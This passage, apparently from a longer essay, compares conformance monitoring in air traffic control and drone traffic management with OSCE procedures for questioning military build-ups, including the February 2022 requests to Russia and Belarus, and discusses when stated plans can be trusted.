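Reynolds and Hansman found a documented reason for the chosen limit in only one of these tools, the Precision Runway Monitor, which monitors aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. Neither aircraft may enter a strip between the two approach paths. If the system predicts that an aircraft will enter the strip within ten seconds, it warns a controller whose only job is to watch these landings. If the aircraft enters the strip, the controller tells the aircraft on the other path to turn away.

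To set the limits, the designers recorded more than 4,000 approaches to Memphis airport and measured how far aircraft normally wander, how quickly controllers react, how long radio messages take to get through, and how quickly pilots respond. A simulation then drew a value at random from each set of measurements and calculated how close two aircraft would come after one blundered. The designers ran it many times and chose settings that kept the risk of collision to no more than 4 in 100 million pairs of approaches, the estimated risk for ordinary instrument landings. US regulators allowed independent landings with this system on runways 3,400 feet apart, down from the previous minimum of 4,300.

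The controller doesn't need to know why the first aircraft strayed. The order to turn away protects the second aircraft without punishing the first. A false alarm usually leads to little more than another attempt at landing, whereas missing a real deviation could kill everyone on both aircraft. The monitor should therefore act on quite weak evidence and consider blame later.

### Faster detection with better evidence

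Away from the runway, controllers have more time but also more aircraft to watch, so frequent false alarms are a bigger problem. Reynolds and Hansman looked for a measure that would react faster without raising more of them. For each quantity the monitor can observe, such as position or heading, they took the gap between the observed and expected values and divided it by the gap that is normal in ordinary flight. They then averaged the results:

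CR = (1/n) × Σ |observed − expected| / normal range.

The normal range is twice the standard deviation, so a conforming aircraft should stay within it about 95% of the time. The monitor raises an alarm when the score, called the conformance residual (CR), passes a threshold.

They tested this on a Boeing 737 whose pilot flew straight for about ten minutes and then deliberately turned 10° off course, with the controllers' agreement. They also took a planned descent from the same tests and treated it as if nobody had approved it:

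| | Data from the aircraft | Data from ground radar |
|---|---|---|
| Time between position reports | 1 second | 12 seconds |
| Normal range of position | 0.05 nautical miles | 0.75 nautical miles |
| Normal range of heading | 1.12° | 4.67° |
| Time to detect the turn, with few false alarms | 5–15 seconds | 60–85 seconds |
| Time to detect the descent | 8 seconds | 22 seconds |

An aircraft that is 0.1 nautical miles off its route and 2.24° off its heading scores 2 with the aircraft's own data, well outside the normal range. With radar data it scores only 0.3, because radar errors could easily produce gaps of that size. The difference matters most for the descent, because the aircraft had dropped 700 feet by the time the descent showed up in the radar data, and controllers may keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically.

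These detection times come from a single aircraft. The researchers also counted false alarms on the same ten minutes of flight they used to set the normal ranges, and ten minutes is too short to establish a low false-alarm rate.

Later work found smaller gains from better calculations. *An Algorithm for Conformance Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (Seah, Aligawesa and Hwang, 2010) reports average detection times up to 7 seconds shorter than those of a monitor that used position alone, at false-alarm rates below 10%.

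Turns are harder to monitor than straight flight because pilots and autopilots begin and end them at different moments. Reynolds and Hansman's test aircraft took two different paths through the same turn on two different days. If the monitor modeled the turn as an instant change of direction, the score that triggered an alarm had to be about ten times as high as in straight flight to avoid a false alarm. Modeling the turn as a rounded corner reduced this to about three times. A monitor should similarly allow more leeway wherever a plan calls for a change.

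### When the monitor has an old plan

An aircraft that follows its instructions can still set off an alarm, because controllers often change a route by radio without entering the change in the computer. Reynolds and Hansman cite observations from the late 1990s in which as many as 70–80% of the route changes given by voice had no matching entry.

One of Reynolds and Hansman's test flights probably shows this. The aircraft skipped a waypoint and flew straight towards a later one, up to 40 nautical miles from the route in the computer. They infer that a controller had approved the shortcut and remembered it rather than entering it in the computer, since most of it lay within that controller's own area. In the terms used earlier, the controller had released the pilot from the old route, but the ledger still listed it.

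Unrecorded changes can outnumber real departures. Suppose that, out of 1,000 flights, controllers reroute 150 by voice without recording the changes, and two other pilots leave their assigned routes. A program that compares each flight with the computer's plan will flag 152 aircraft, 150 of which are following instructions. The program could avoid some of these false alarms by allowing larger deviations, and Reynolds and Hansman think this is one reason many tools have wide limits. But it would then take longer to notice the two real departures.

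Recording the changes automatically would be a better remedy. Aircraft can also transmit the route programmed into their onboard computers. In one of Reynolds and Hansman's examples, the controller expects an aircraft to turn towards one waypoint, but the crew has programmed another. A monitor that could see the programmed route would notice the mismatch before the aircraft reached the turn. This is like reading an AI agent's private plan, except that the crew has made an honest mistake and will welcome the correction.

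If an aircraft has already left its route, the monitor can look for another plan that fits what the aircraft is doing. Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, suggest repeating the comparison with different routes or autopilot settings until one matches. Even if none matches well, this can rule out some explanations. A controller can also ask the pilot.

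But asking takes time, and controllers may stop asking if most alarms are false. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them to be false. These alerts warned of possible collisions rather than departures from a plan, but both kinds carry the same risk that a controller who has seen hundreds of false alerts will ignore a real one.

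### Drones that report themselves

Small drones fly in numbers that human controllers couldn't follow individually, so software does much of the monitoring. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548, sets common rules for the companies that supply it. The process works as follows:

1. The operator files an *operational intent*, which consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
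2. The operator's service provider compares these blocks with those of other drones and resolves any overlaps that the local rules forbid.
3. When the flight begins, the plan enters the state "Activated". The drone conforms as long as it stays inside its blocks.
4. If the drone leaves its blocks, the plan becomes "Nonconforming" or, if the flight is in more serious trouble, "Contingent". The provider can detect this from position reports, or the operator can report it.
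5. The provider tells other affected providers where the drone is likely to go. This may be a specific route or, if nobody knows the route, a wide area.

A nonconforming flight can return to the Activated state, but its provider must first coordinate the plan with the others again.

The same labels apply whether the wind blew the drone off course or its operator took a shortcut. Other operators mainly need to know where the drone is going, and an operator who can report trouble without admitting fault has less reason to hide it.

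The standard handles repeated departures through a second service, which tracks how well each operator keeps to its plans over many flights, to make sure that the system as a whole stays safe enough. An operator who often takes shortcuts should therefore stand out, even if each departure looks excusable on its own. But the operator could avoid detection by reserving far more airspace than it needs, because a drone with a very large block will rarely leave it. Such a vague plan also keeps other drones out. The 2021 version of F3548 has no rules on fair access to airspace, although it requires providers to keep records that could inform such rules later.

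According to the standard's own safety analysis, planning flights so that they don't overlap makes collisions between drones about 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The reduction depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones leave their plans. A simplified calculation can assume that planning prevents every collision between two drones that keep to their plans, and no others. If one drone in 1,000 is outside its plan, about one pair in 500 includes such a drone, so planning makes collisions about 500 times less likely. If one drone in 100 is outside its plan, the reduction is only about 50 times.

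Regulators have started to use the standard. In the European Union, Regulation 2021/664 lets member states require a conformance monitoring service in *U-space*, the airspace set aside for managed drone traffic. When a drone strays too far from its authorised flight, the service alerts the operator and warns others nearby. According to ASTM (2023), the U-space guidance names F3548 as a possible means of compliance. ASTM began a revision in February 2023 to cover negotiation between operators, priority for some flights and related questions of fairness.

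In the United States, the FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires providers of conformance monitoring to submit a test report, but not detailed results. Such a report can show that the software works as specified. It is less useful for finding out how often drones leave their plans in everyday use, a rate the safety calculation depends on.

### Asking a neighbour about its army

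The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) include Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and the United States. Under an agreement called the Vienna Document 2011, they notify one another of any military activity involving at least 9,000 troops, including support troops. The agreement also sets thresholds for heavy weapons and allows inspections.

Chapter III of the document covers activity that looks unusual, whether or not anyone has announced it:

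1. A worried state asks the state responsible for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can call a meeting with that state, which other concerned states may attend.
3. It can then call a meeting of all OSCE members, which recommends ways to calm the situation.

The suspected state can also invite the others to visit the area. But these steps include no penalty for refusing to answer. OSCE commitments are politically binding, so a state that ignores them risks its reputation and any sanctions other states choose to impose.

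### February 2022

Two of these procedures were under way at the same time in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine asked Russia about the troops near its border. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia asked Belarus about "Union Resolve 2022", a joint exercise with Russia on Belarusian territory.

| Date | Ukraine's request to Russia | The Baltic states' request to Belarus |
|---|---|---|
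| 9 February | | Lithuania asks on behalf of all three |
| 11 February | Ukraine asks for an explanation | Belarus replies |
| 14 February | | Belarus attends the first meeting |
| 15 February | Russia stays away from the first meeting | |
| 16 February | | Belarus attends the meeting of all members |
| 18 February | Russia stays away from the meeting of all members | |
| 24 February | Russia invades Ukraine, partly from Belarus | |

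(Ukraine's delegation dated the first meeting about Russia to 16 February, but Canada and the European Union both gave the 15th.)

The delegations at the last of these meetings described Russia's reply differently. In OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Canada referred to a response that made no attempt to address Ukraine's concerns. Germany, speaking also for France, said that Russia "did not reply properly" and gave no information at all. These accounts are compatible if Russia sent a message without an explanation. A monitor that only recorded whether a reply had arrived would have counted such a message as an answer.

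Russia did not attend, but the other delegations reported several of its positions. It denied that it meant to attack Ukraine, disputed that the procedure was legitimate, and accused Ukraine of planning to retake the Donbas, the eastern region partly held by Russian-backed forces. It also said that some units had finished their exercises and were going home.

The last of these statements was an announced plan that the other states could check. Ukraine estimated that 126,500 to 150,000 Russian troops were close to its border or in occupied Crimea, and it saw no sign that they were leaving. Canada said satellite images showed more units arriving. Ukraine also pointed out that in 2021 Russia had said troops and equipment near the border would go home after exercises, but much of the equipment had stayed. Germany and France said they would "hold Russia to its word" but had not yet seen convincing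 action.

### Belarus attends and replies

Belarus appeared much more cooperative. It replied within two days, attended both meetings and invited Lithuania and Latvia to watch the end of the exercise, from 18 to 20 February. Several delegations thanked it for taking part. But according to the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Belarus never told them how many troops were involved or when the Russians would leave.

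Belarus claimed that the exercise was below the notification thresholds, which was hard to believe. In January, a Belarusian general had said that almost all of the country's armed forces would take part, together with Russian units. The United States estimated that Russia had sent about 30,000 troops to Belarus, more than three times the threshold for the whole exercise. Belarus had also refused a Latvian inspection, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, even though it was holding a large exercise at the time.

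Belarus also said that some Russian units were not part of the exercise but were helping to guard parts of the border that its own forces couldn't reinforce. The United States asked what these troops were reinforcing and why they were needed then. An excuse like this makes the announced end date less useful, because troops outside the exercise have no reason to leave when it ends. On 20 February, when the exercise was due to finish, Belarus announced that joint activities with the Russian forces would continue, citing tension in the Donbas. Four days later, Russian troops crossed into Ukraine from Belarus.

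Belarus may not have known what Russia was planning, so its assurance that the exercise threatened nobody could have been either a lie or an honest statement about troops it didn't control. The other states couldn't tell which, but they could see that the claim about troop numbers was implausible, and that was reason enough not to rely on the assurance.

### What a refusal was worth

Attending a meeting is easy, even for a state with something to hide, so attendance reveals little about its intentions. Refusing is more informative, but Russia had refused before. After Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine used the same procedure in April 2014 and Russia stayed away, but its full-scale invasion came almost eight years later. Another Russian build-up led to a round of OSCE recommendations in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring.

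A state might refuse because it is preparing to attack, but also because it wants its neighbours to fear an attack. In the second case, a full explanation would remove the threat. The following invented numbers show what a monitor could learn from a refusal, and then from seeing that reinforcements kept arriving after an announced withdrawal:

| | Going home | Applying pressure | Preparing to attack |
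|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that such a state refuses to attend | 10% | 80% | 95% |
| Probability after the refusal | 7% | 58% | 35% |
| Chance that its reinforcements keep arriving | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| Probability after both | 1% | 51% | 48% |

With these numbers, the refusal makes it very unlikely that the troops are going home. It helps much less in distinguishing pressure from an attack, because states with either aim usually refuse. The arrival of reinforcements helps more, but still leaves the two about equally likely. The calculation assumes that a state's decision to attend and its troop movements are independent once its aim is known.

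A monitor can act before settling this question. If failing to prepare for an invasion is 20 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of an attack is above about 5%. The probability in the table is above that level from the start. The refusal matters more for responses that would do serious harm if Russia were only bluffing, such as heavy economic sanctions imposed in advance. Precautions can also backfire, because a neighbour's defensive preparations may look like plans for an attack, and Russia accused Ukraine of planning one.

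Canada asked why Russia, if it was really bringing troops home, didn't disclose their numbers, locations and return dates. A state that is withdrawing loses little by publishing these facts, and its neighbours can then check each unit's departure. The European Union asked Russia for the same details and for a visit to the exercise areas. The United States asked Belarus to allow helicopter flights over its exercise and inspections to confirm that the troops had left. The responses to these requests would have given a monitor far more evidence than attendance, because a state planning an attack would have had to refuse them or risk exposure.

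### Why controllers can believe pilots

Farrell and Rabin's test of a stated plan helps explain why the two systems perform so differently. A pilot who says "I'm turning left to avoid a storm" normally wants the controller to believe it only if it is true, because a misled controller might send another aircraft into the same airspace. A government that says "this is only an exercise" wants others to believe it even more if it is planning an attack. A controller can therefore treat the pilot's explanation as evidence before checking it, but the government's claim is evidence only to the extent that others can verify it.

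Both systems have numerical limits, but air traffic controllers can measure more for themselves than foreign governments can. Radar shows a controller roughly where an aircraft is, whatever its pilot says. Foreign governments can count some tanks and camps from satellites, but the state they are questioning has the most reliable troop numbers. Governments also have far fewer cases to learn from. The designers of the runway monitor could study thousands of ordinary landings before deciding how much deviation to allow, but there have been too few large build-ups on European borders to calculate how often a refusal precedes an attack.

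A hijacked flight is more like the military case, because a hijacker has every reason to give a controller a false explanation. When security is at stake, the controller has to rely on where the aircraft is going. Some military exercises, such as Lithuania's, are more like ordinary flights, since the state holding them has an interest in showing its neighbours that they are only exercises. In the same month that Belarus withheld its troop numbers, Lithuania had already notified the other states of its exercises with allied forces and was preparing to host two Belarusian officers as observers.
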